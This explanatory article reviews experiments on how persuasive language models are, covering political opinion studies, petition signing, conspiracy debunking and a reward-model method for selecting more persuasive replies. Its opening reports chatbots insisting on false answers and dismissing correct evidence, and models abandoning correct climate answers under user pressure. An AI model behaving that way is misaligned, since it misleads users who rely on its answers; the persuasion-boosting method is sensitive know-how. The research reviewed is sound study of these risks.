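# How persuasive language models are, and what it costs when they argue for a wrong answer

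## How is the persuasiveness of a language model measured?

The persuasiveness of a language model is how much people change their opinions or beliefs because of what it writes or says to them. A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Since 2023, psychologists, political scientists and AI companies have measured persuasiveness in experiments with many thousands of people. They usually instruct a model to argue for a position and then ask the people it argued with what they think. Chatbots also argue without this instruction when they defend an answer that a user disputes, and sometimes that answer is false.

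In September 2026 a content creator who goes by Husk posted a recording of such a dispute, which began when Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". According to Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, the voice mode answered three, spelled the word out with all four e's, and answered three again. It repeated that answer through several more objections. An OpenAI employee later explained that the answers came from an older model, GPT-Live-1, and that the voice mode can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. Google's Gemini 3 went further in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025. Karpathy showed it news articles and images, which it dismissed as fabrications, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google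 Search Corrects Its Confusion*.

Neither error could do much harm because Husk and Karpathy already knew the right answer, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know.

A model insists when it keeps arguing for an answer after the user disputes it, and yields when it drops or reverses the answer because of the dispute. The model's original answer may be right or wrong, so a dispute has four possible outcomes.

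| | Model insists | Model yields |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | The user hears more arguments for a true answer | The user loses a true answer that the model had already given |
| Model is wrong | The user hears more arguments for a false answer | The false answer falls away, though the user's own answer may be false too |

Husk's recording belongs in the lower left cell. An experiment by UNESCO and University College London, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026), belongs in the upper right. Researchers obtained correct answers about climate from fifteen models and then kept disagreeing. Every model eventually adopted some incorrect claims, though not on every question. The word "yield" does not cover cases where a model changes its answer because the user has brought better evidence.

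The harm or good a model does by insisting on an answer depends on how much its arguments change people's views. The persuasion experiments measure that change.

### The standard experiment

The largest set of these experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used a procedure that is typical of the field:

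1. Volunteers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, pass a short writing test, read a consent form that mentions a possible conversation with an AI model, and give some details about themselves.
2. A computer assigns each person a political issue at random. The person rates agreement with three statements about it, each from 0 to 100, and explains the rating in a text box.
3. Chance also decides who enters the treatment group, where a model has instructions to argue for a fixed position, and who enters the control group, which has no persuasive conversation.
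4. The conversation runs for at least two and at most ten turns. The average was seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and still collect their fee.
5. Everyone rates the same statements again, and the researchers explain the purpose of the study.
6. In the first of the three studies, the researchers also contacted participants again a month later.

The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average second rating minus the control group's. It is measured in percentage points (pp), each equal to one step on the 0 to 100 scale.

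Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, in everything except the conversation. The control group is necessary because second ratings differ from first ratings even when nobody has argued for anything. People think again, or put the slider in a slightly different place. The first rating still has a use, which is to reduce noise. Most of the variation in second ratings comes from where people started, so researchers fit an equation of the form

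second rating = a + b × (1 if treated, 0 if control) + c × first rating + error

and report b as the persuasive effect.

Participants who quit partway can bias this calculation. If a model's arguments annoy some people so much that they quit, those who remain will look more persuadable than the original group. In the different parts of the *Levers* study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment. Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses assuming that none of these people had changed their views, and the main results held.

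### What a 10-point effect means

Suppose 200 people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to cars" and are randomly split into two groups of 100, each with an average rating of 40. The treated group talks with a model that argues for closing the centre, and its average rises to 52. The control group chats with a model about cooking, and its average rises to 42. The persuasive effect is 52 − 42 = 10 percentage points, because the control group's rise suggests that 2 of the 12 points the treated group gained would have come without any argument.

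This does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Take 50 as the line between opposing and supporting the closure, and consider some ways in which the treated group could have gone from 40 to 52:

- All 100 people start at 40 and rise by 12. All 100 change sides.
- Half start at 20 and half at 60, and everyone rises by 12. Nobody changes sides.
- Half start at 20 and half at 60. Twenty people jump from 20 to 80 and the rest stay where they were. Twenty change sides.

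The average is the same in every case, but real data seem to look most like the last one. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after every message from a model instructed to argue against whichever side they leaned towards. Of 84 people, 44 moved by only about 4 points on average. The other 40 moved by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The overall average of about 23 points fits neither group. The statistical method behind this split sorts people into groups whether or not a real gap separates them, so it is uncertain whether there are two distinct types of listener, although people's responses clearly varied widely.

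Researchers can also count how many people change sides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with a model. That number is easier to picture than an average shift, but it is not a persuasive effect in the sense above, because some opponents would have switched to support on a second rating even without the conversation.

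### Choices that change the result

Early studies often measured persuasiveness without using conversations. In April 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Esin Durmus and colleagues. They chose 56 claims on issues where few people hold firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and collected arguments of about 250 words for each claim from human participants and several Claude models. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and rated the claim again. The researchers measured persuasiveness as the average increase in support. In all, 3,832 people took part. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored slightly below the human-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each generation of models scored higher than the one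 before.

Most readers moved by one point or not at all. One point on a 7-point scale equals about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so a reader whose view had shifted a little had to report either no change or a large one. Anthropic's researchers themselves listed other limits: readers may stay close to their first answer, a single argument leaves out the back-and-forth of a real discussion, and the study did not check whether the changes lasted.

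The dialogue experiments that followed addressed much of this with finer scales, control groups whose drift the researchers subtract, and later follow-ups. They also allowed researchers to test whether conversation persuades more than a written message. In the *Levers* study, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.94 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues note that smaller recent studies had suggested otherwise. Their own sample is large enough to establish that conversations persuade more than short messages, but not to explain why. Some of the gain may come from the amount of text, since seven turns contain far more than 200 words.

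In all of these experiments the model was instructed to persuade. An assistant that makes an honest error, meaning a false answer given with no instruction to deceive and no sign of doubt, may defend that answer without any such instruction. The experiments therefore show what a model can do when it tries to change someone's mind, which may be more than it does when it only defends its own answer. Some recent studies look for incidental influence instead. *DeliberationBench* (2026) encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner on a policy topic, while a control group talked with it about travel. It compared the shifts in opinion with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue at length before giving their opinion. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied multi-turn spoken conversations. Its models were almost always accommodating towards the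 user, which affected how people experienced the conversation but not how far their opinions moved. Both designs are closer to ordinary use, but they measure changes in opinion rather than whether people accept a false factual answer.

Researchers also differ in what they count as persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies whose outcomes included attitude change, support for a policy, intentions, compliance with a request, and ratings of how effective a message seemed, which can be high even when readers don't change their opinions.

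A stricter test of persuasion is whether it changes what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave participants the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address after talking with a model instructed to get them to sign. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, or about 20 more signatures for every 100 participants. A large shift in opinion on a 0 to 100 scale is a poor guide to what people will do. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05. Fifteen combinations are too few to exclude a moderate correlation, but the second experiment, which tested eight persuasion strategies, found no significant link either.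 In that experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

The size of an effect also depends on what researchers compare it with. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, models moved people about 13 points relative to a neutral chat, but only 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. Anthropic's 2024 finding of near parity likewise depended on its human writers being ordinary study participants rather than experts in persuasion. Neither comparison quite fits a dispute with a mistaken assistant, where the relevant effect is the difference between what the user believes after the model insists and what the same user would have believed had it yielded.

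### Answers that please the researcher

Participants know they are in a study, and someone who has just spent nine minutes hearing arguments for a policy can guess why they are asked to rate it again. They may report a shift out of politeness or to seem open-minded. Anthropic's researchers raised this possibility about their own results. As a check, they had people read arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found that ratings hardly changed. This is evidence against careless clicking but a weak test of politeness, because someone who would report a shift on content moderation to be agreeable has little reason to do so on an undisputed fact.

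Giving the control group a neutral conversation leaves a similar gap. It accounts for the effects of answering the same question twice or spending ten minutes with a chatbot, but not for politeness, because people who talked about travel heard no argument they might politely agree with. Comparing two persuaders is safer. If both groups hear a case for the same policy, politeness should raise both averages by about the same amount and cancel out. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. Behavioural outcomes also help, because handing over a real email address is a bigger commitment than moving a slider.

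The remaining safeguard is to survey people again later. A month after the first *Levers* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The 2026 contest followed up after a median of ten months, when the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects which last for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points may have been real changes of opinion that faded, or answers that never reflected an opinion, and researchers cannot tell which from a later survey.

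## How far can a conversation with a model shift political opinions?

Two large studies of this question came out on the same day in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. David Rand, a computational social scientist, was a senior author of both. The *Nature* study tested whether models could change voters' preferences between election candidates, about whom many voters have firm views. The *Science* study, *Levers*, compared 19 models on 707 political issues to find out what makes some more persuasive than others. The researchers instructed the models to persuade in both studies.

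### Three elections and a ballot measure

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election for their *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to their vote, and wrote about why it mattered and how the candidates differed on it. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with a model randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. The model had the participant's ratings and written answers, could draw on web searches, and was instructed to be positive, respectful and fact-based. Afterwards, participants rated the candidates again.

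The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, where the models argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. A fourth experiment, in the week before the 2024 US election, concerned Question 4 in Massachusetts, a proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. The researchers divided its 501 participants by initial support into strong opponents (below 20 out of 100), strong supporters (above 80) and everyone in between.

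The election experiments had no control group. Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked with a model supporting one side to people who had talked with a model supporting the other, so the difference between the groups combines both models' effects. If one model moves people 2 points towards Trump and the other moves people 2 points towards Harris, the difference is 4 points. Only the strong opponents and supporters in Massachusetts had a proper control group, in which a model argued that cats are better than dogs.

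| Setting | People | What the researchers compared | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | Pro-Trump and pro-Harris models | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian election | 766 | Pro-Poilievre and pro-Carney models | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish election | 523 | Pro-Nawrocki and pro-Trzaskowski models | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts, people in between | 193 | "Yes" and "no" models | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
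| Massachusetts, strong opponents | 99 | "Yes" model and control group | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | "No" model and control group | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) |

The Canadian and Polish rows leave out participants whose model had special restrictions, such as a ban on using facts. In those two countries, each model moved people about 5 points from their starting position. If the two US models had equal effects, each moved people about 1.4 points. Rand told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect". The gap between the two US models was larger when conversations were about policy (about 3.8 points) than about the candidates' personal qualities (about 2.0).

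The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. The share of Americans who intended to vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a pro-Harris conversation than after a pro-Trump one. In Canada the corresponding differences were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre.

The American models also encouraged people who already supported their candidate to vote, and tried to persuade the other side's supporters to stay at home, for example by arguing that a single vote changes nothing. The encouragement raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2 to 3 points. The arguments for abstaining had no detectable effect.

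Sources conflict on how much participants knew about the models' aims. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, states that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to Lin and colleagues' supplement, the American participants read beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and learned about its instructions only at the end. People who expect to be persuaded may be more guarded, so if the supplement is correct, the results would be a better guide to how chatbots affect users who trust them.

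### Compared with political advertising

The study's pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. In *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) describe this as roughly four times the average effect of campaign advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections.

That comparison probably overstates the model's advantage. It implies that the average advertisement has an effect of about one point, but the model's 3.9 points come from a group of Harris's opponents, who had plenty of room to move towards her. One model's effect was nearer 1.4 points when averaged over supporters and opponents. Participants had also agreed in advance to give the conversation several minutes of their attention. One referee said that distraction and cynicism might reduce the effect in a real campaign, and asked Lin and colleagues to tone down the claim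 that the models beat traditional advertisements. *Nature* published the referees' reports under the study's title at submission, *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues*.

### What remained a month later

Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again more than a month after the conversation, and 84% responded. The main analysis related each person's change of preference after a month to the change immediately after the conversation:

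change after a month = a + b × immediate change + c × first rating + error

A b of 1 means the whole immediate change lasted, and a b of 0 means none did. The estimate was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44), the source of the widely repeated statement that about a third of the effect persisted. It fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original view.

This method can show persistence where there is none. Suppose the conversation changes nobody's mind, and each rating is the person's real view plus a small random error in setting the slider. The first two ratings are then imperfect measures of the same view, and both help to predict the third, so b is above zero even though nothing has persisted. Lin and colleagues support their method with simulations, but these include no random error in the first two ratings.

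Comparing the two groups directly avoids the problem. After a month, the gap between people who had talked with the pro-Trump and pro-Harris models was about 26% of its original size and not significantly different from zero. The original gap was only 2.9 points, so about 0.7 points remained, which is too small to detect reliably with fewer than 2,000 people. The American data are therefore consistent with a lasting effect but don't establish one. In an exploratory analysis, people in the pro-Harris group were still 3.0 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, but there was no corresponding effect for Trump. The first *Levers* study is firmer evidence that some of the change lasts, because 36% to 42% of it remained after a month.

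### Who moved, and from where

People moved towards the side the model argued for, and opponents moved further than supporters. In the *Levers* study, the average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 among participants who initially disagreed with the model's position. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in the three elections shifted towards the candidate they liked less.

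Part of this difference arises because the scale ends at 100, so someone who rates a policy at 95 can rise by only 5 points. Still, a conversation of a few short messages moved the strong opponents in Massachusetts, who had started below 20, by about 15 points. Some psychologists have argued that people dismiss facts that threaten their political loyalties, which implies that these opponents should have hardly moved.

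Strong supporters of the Massachusetts measure moved only 5.6 points when a model argued against it, although they had just as much room to move. Both intervals are wide and they overlap slightly, so the difference may be due to chance, or the case for legalisation may have been easier to make. An extreme starting opinion did not by itself determine how far a person moved.

How much people have already heard may be a better predictor. Lin and colleagues suggest that effects were small in the American election because voters knew so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. Consistent with this, the largest gap appeared on a ballot measure that most people had probably thought little about, and the smallest on one of the most heavily covered contests in the world. But the experiments also differed in country, date, models and procedure,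 and one referee suspected that the design accounted for some of the difference between the US and the other two elections. Nobody has separated these explanations, for instance by testing the same voters on familiar and unfamiliar candidates.

### Larger models persuade somewhat better

The *Levers* study compared causes of persuasiveness. To test the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues took open models with half a billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and gave them all the same further training on 100,000 examples of general conversation. Without this step, comparing small and large models would be misleading, because developers also train their models in different ways after the initial training on text. Among the models given this shared training, each tenfold increase in the computing used for initial training added 1.8 points to the persuasive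 effect. Across all 17 models in this analysis, including commercial ones, it added 1.6 points (1.1 to 2.1).

Among the commercial models alone, size had no reliable effect. The most persuasive was the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025, at 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger, reached 10.5 and 9.1. The March version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in a direct comparison. The two versions are presumably the same size, so the difference must come from OpenAI's later training. By the study's estimate, a hundredfold increase in computing would add only 3.2 points.

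OpenAI has not said that it trained GPT-4o to persuade. The model's gain in persuasiveness may be a side effect of training for something else, such as fuller answers. If so, an ordinary update can unintentionally make an assistant noticeably more persuasive, including when the assistant is wrong.

The newest models in both studies date from the first half of 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, the models shifted opinions by 12.9 points more than a neutral chat did, slightly above the best single model in the *Levers* study. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the larger effect to newer models.

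### How to train a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. In one method, they trained models further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The other method left the model itself unchanged and selected among its replies. It relies on a reward model, a second model whose only job is to give each possible reply a score. The procedure was as follows:

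1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o argued for a political position, along with participants' opinions before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from everything said so far, how much a given reply would change the person's belief.
3. In a new conversation, whenever it was the persuading model's turn, it wrote at least twelve different replies.
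4. The reward model scored each of them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.
5. The same selection took place at every later turn.

On open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points, from a starting level of 7.3. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the study's preprint that the smallest model in this test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of this size can run on a laptop, so matching the persuasiveness of a leading commercial model from 2024 does not require a large company's resources.

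Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter, and a little statistics shows why that would be so. Suppose the persuasiveness of the possible replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's scores have correlation r with their real persuasiveness. The best-scoring of twelve replies then beats an average reply by about

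1.63 × r × s

where 1.63 is the expected maximum of twelve draws from a standard bell curve. A model that writes nearly the same reply twelve times has an s close to zero, and even a perfect reward model can't gain much from choosing among them. The method would probably work better with more variety. In the experiment all the candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect larger gains from a reward model that could also choose between strategies.

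### Instructions and conversation

For each conversation, the researchers instructed the model to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Some drew on well-known ideas about human persuasion, such as storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking people about their experiences and listening before making a case). Another was to focus on facts and evidence. For comparison, a basic prompt consisted only of "Be as persuasive as you can".

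The basic prompt shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the facts-and-evidence prompt shifted them by 10.6. The next-best strategy beat the basic prompt by 1.4 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. These results apply to models instructed to use the strategies. Deep canvassing may depend on the feeling that another person is really listening, which people may not get from a chatbot. Personalisation added only about 0.4 points.

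Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message shifted opinions by around 3 points more, a larger gain than any of these instructions produced. Earlier that year, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their experiments covered controversial issues in the United States, and the gap between the results for the American and Canadian elections suggests that the issue and the country may matter.

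The researchers then estimated the combined effect of the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. To keep lucky results from inflating the estimate, they picked the best conditions using one part of the data and measured their effect in another. The estimated effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed.

### Do facts do the persuading?

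In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand attributes models' ability to change minds to the large number of factual claims they supply for their side. The evidence comes from measuring claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in one conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

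Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more. The correlation across strategies was 0.77, but it is uncertain (0.09 to 0.99) because it is based on only eight strategies. Each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Across all conditions in the study, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

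A more basic problem is that the experiment doesn't show whether making more claims causes more persuasion. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so they know that the facts-and-evidence prompt caused more persuasion, but they did not assign the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also write longer replies, sound more expert, or answer the person's actual objection where a model told to use stories would give an anecdote. Any of these could be what persuades people, even if the number of claims rises at the same time. A cleaner test would keep the length, tone and line of argument fixed and vary only how many facts the model includes.

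Arithmetic with the study's figures also suggests that claims explain only part of the effect. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims. At 0.3 points each, they would account for 1.7 points of the 9.4-point average effect, although the first few claims may have more effect than later ones. In the open models, selecting replies with a reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which should be worth about 0.35 points. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points, so the selected replies must have been better in some other way. The estimate is closer for the combination of all the most persuasive features, where about 17 extra claims predict a gain of 5.1 points and the actual gain was 6.5.

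Lin and colleagues instead tested what happens when a model argues without facts. The first version of their paper only reported which strategies were correlated with persuasion, and a referee objected that this could not show which of them worked. In their experiments in Canada and Poland, they therefore included a group of participants whose model was told not to use facts. Without facts, the gap between the two models shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

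This is stronger evidence than the correlation because participants were randomly assigned to the models. But besides facts, the prompt banned rationality, critical thinking, counterevidence and any persuasion based on reasons. Another referee called it "extremely lobotomizing". In one of the resulting messages, the model compared Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. The experiment shows that a model with arguments persuades far better than one reduced to metaphors, but it doesn't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the reasoning that connects them.

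Elaborate instructions seem to matter less than either. In Poland, one group's model had a shorter prompt with no advice about being respectful, citing facts or using analogies. The gap between the two candidates' models was 1.8 points smaller than with the full prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the range was from 6.3 points smaller to 2.7 larger). The shorter prompt still told the model to favour a particular candidate and to make the participant do the same. An assistant defending a wrong answer has no such goal, but it may still answer an objection with several supporting claims, and neither study measured how persuasive that is. Most of the claims in both studies were accurate, though in the *Levers* study the most persuasive models and prompts tended to produce the least accurate claims.

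## Can a model talk people out of false beliefs?

Most conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful people, are false, so someone who comes to doubt one has usually become more accurate. A change in someone's opinion of a tax or a candidate is hard to score this way. Conspiracy theories are also a hard test of persuasion, because many psychologists hold that they meet a need, such as feeling in control or unique, and that believers therefore dismiss counterevidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that most believers had never heard counterevidence that addressed their own reasons (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, *Science*, September 2024).

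Their experiment went as follows:

1. Each participant describes a conspiracy theory they find credible, and then the evidence or events that led them to it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo condenses the description into one sentence. The participant rates it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. A computer randomly assigns 60% of people to the treatment group and 40% to the control group. Everyone knows that they will be talking with an AI.
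4. In the treatment group, the model receives the theory, the person's reasons and the rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing. It replies to the reasons, and the conversation runs for three rounds, or about eight minutes. The control group talks with the model about firefighters, American medicine, or cats and dogs.
5. Everyone rates the same sentence again. In the first of the two experiments, the researchers also asked for ratings ten days and two months later.

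The analysis covered 2,190 Americans who had named a conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it at 50 or higher. The model's arguments against the theory lowered belief by 16.8 points in the first experiment (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7) and 12.3 in the second (10.1 to 14.7). The widely quoted figure of 20% is a relative fall, such as from 80 to 64. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

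Earlier attempts to counter conspiracy beliefs had an average effect of about 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings are spread). Costello and colleagues report 1.15 and 0.79, but part of this gap arises because they divided by the spread of ratings before the conversation. That spread was small because only people in the upper half of the scale could take part. In a later replication, the spread was 15.6 points before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Dividing the 16.8-point effect by the larger number gives about 0.7, which is still several times the earlier average. Many of the earlier studies also had a different aim, such as making people in general more resistant to conspiracy theories.

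The effect hardly faded. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, average belief changed by 0.03 points (−2.2 to 2.3), whereas people in the *Levers* study lost more than half of their shift in political opinion within a month. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that people keep hearing arguments about politics from both sides, while few hear new ones about the moon landing.

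Belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. Participants in the first experiment rated their belief in 15 popular theories before and after the conversation. The treatment group's average fell by 3.1 points, while the control group's rose by 1.6. For theories that participants already believed, the average fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group, so about a third of the treatment group's fall would probably have happened anyway.

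A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims the model made in a set of example conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. The examples covered 11 major types of conspiracy theory but were only a small part of the material.

Individual reactions can differ widely from the average fall of 20%. The researchers opened their chatbot to the public as DebunkBot, and Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined how visitors' ratings changed. About 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain. The analysis had no control group, the visitors were mostly well-educated Democrats, and some were probably there to tease the bot, so the arguments may not be what made the 17% more certain.

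### The error in the published data

In June 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had found that their analysis did not apply the screening rules described in the manuscript. An error in merging code had also added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis matched the original results in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

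In September 2026, the researchers added corrected files to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The new files cover 2,094 participants who passed the screening, 2,044 of whom have complete ratings. The archive's summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original version and may change slightly.

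Evidence beyond that dataset also supports the main finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The original team has also repeated the experiment with new participants, as part of a project on why debunking works.

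### Removing one feature at a time

Many features of the 2024 conversations might explain their effect. The model was knowledgeable, polite and seemingly neutral, wrote at length, and was trying to persuade. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) randomly assigned 1,290 believers to the original conversation or to a variant that changed one thing.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points (95% interval) |
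|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Model keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Model has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

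These figures are changes from before to after the conversation, because this experiment had no control group. A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, included a control group. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the treatment group and 1.4 in the control group, so the persuasive effect was about 13 points.

Only the last version in the table clearly differed from the original. In that version, the model still told people that their theory was false, but then used analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, versus about 13 in the others. As in the Canadian and Polish election experiments, the instruction removed reasoning along with the facts, so we can't separate their effects.

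The short replies are a better test of whether the number of claims matters. They contained about half as many words as the original and 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. In the *Levers* study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points. Instead, the estimated effect was 2.7 points larger than the original's, and the interval (1.5 points smaller to 6.9 larger) excludes a reduction of that size. For conspiracy theories at least, fewer facts that answer the person's own reasons may persuade as well as a long list.

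The version with instructions to inform is the most relevant to ordinary assistants, which aren't told to change users' minds. Under this instruction, the model cut most of its attempts to build rapport but kept its evidence. Belief fell as far as it did under the instruction to persuade, though the comparison is imprecise and informing could be up to 3.7 points less effective, about a third of the original effect. The model was also told to supply relevant facts and counterarguments, which an ordinary assistant isn't. But an assistant that stands by an answer and explains why is doing much the same thing. Most of a model's power to change beliefs seems to come from its explanations, so a model that isn't trying to persuade would still be able to change them.

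A long exchange isn't necessary either. In the second experiment, a single message that responded to the person's reasons had an effect of 10.3 points. A full conversation added another 2.8 points, close to the gain of about 3 points in the *Levers* study. However, the interval for the 2.8-point gain just includes zero.

Participants probably weren't just deferring to a machine they thought was impartial. People who trusted AI more did change their beliefs more, but even those whose trust was one standard deviation below average moved by 10.7 points. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people. Belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking with a human expert.

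Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, raised a different doubt in Nautilus. Some beliefs tie people to their family, religion or political group, and information doesn't make giving them up any less socially damaging. *Just the Facts* partly tested this by asking participants how many of the people close to them shared their theory. Among the quarter with the most support, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group. The effect was smaller than average, but the study found no reliable link between social support and resistance. Oktar's objection may still hold for people whose whole social life revolves around a theory. Few of them are likely to sign up for online surveys, and even fewer are likely to seek out a chatbot that disagrees with them.

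### When little is known yet

Assistants often have to answer questions about events from the past week, which lack the decades of published evidence available on the moon landing. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of two shootings. The participants were 472 people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and 1,042 who believed them about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The researchers instructed versions of Google's Gemini to persuade people to give up their theories about the event. One comparison group talked about cats and dogs, and another read a list of 15 facts about the event with sources.

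Compared with a chat about pets, debunking conversations had an effect of 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk shooting, roughly half the effect on older theories. Compared with the fact list, the effects were 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list was only about one point more effective than the pet chat. This fits the finding that relevance matters more than quantity, since the list was not tailored to each reader's beliefs. However, people may also have skimmed the list, which is easier to do than skimming a conversation.

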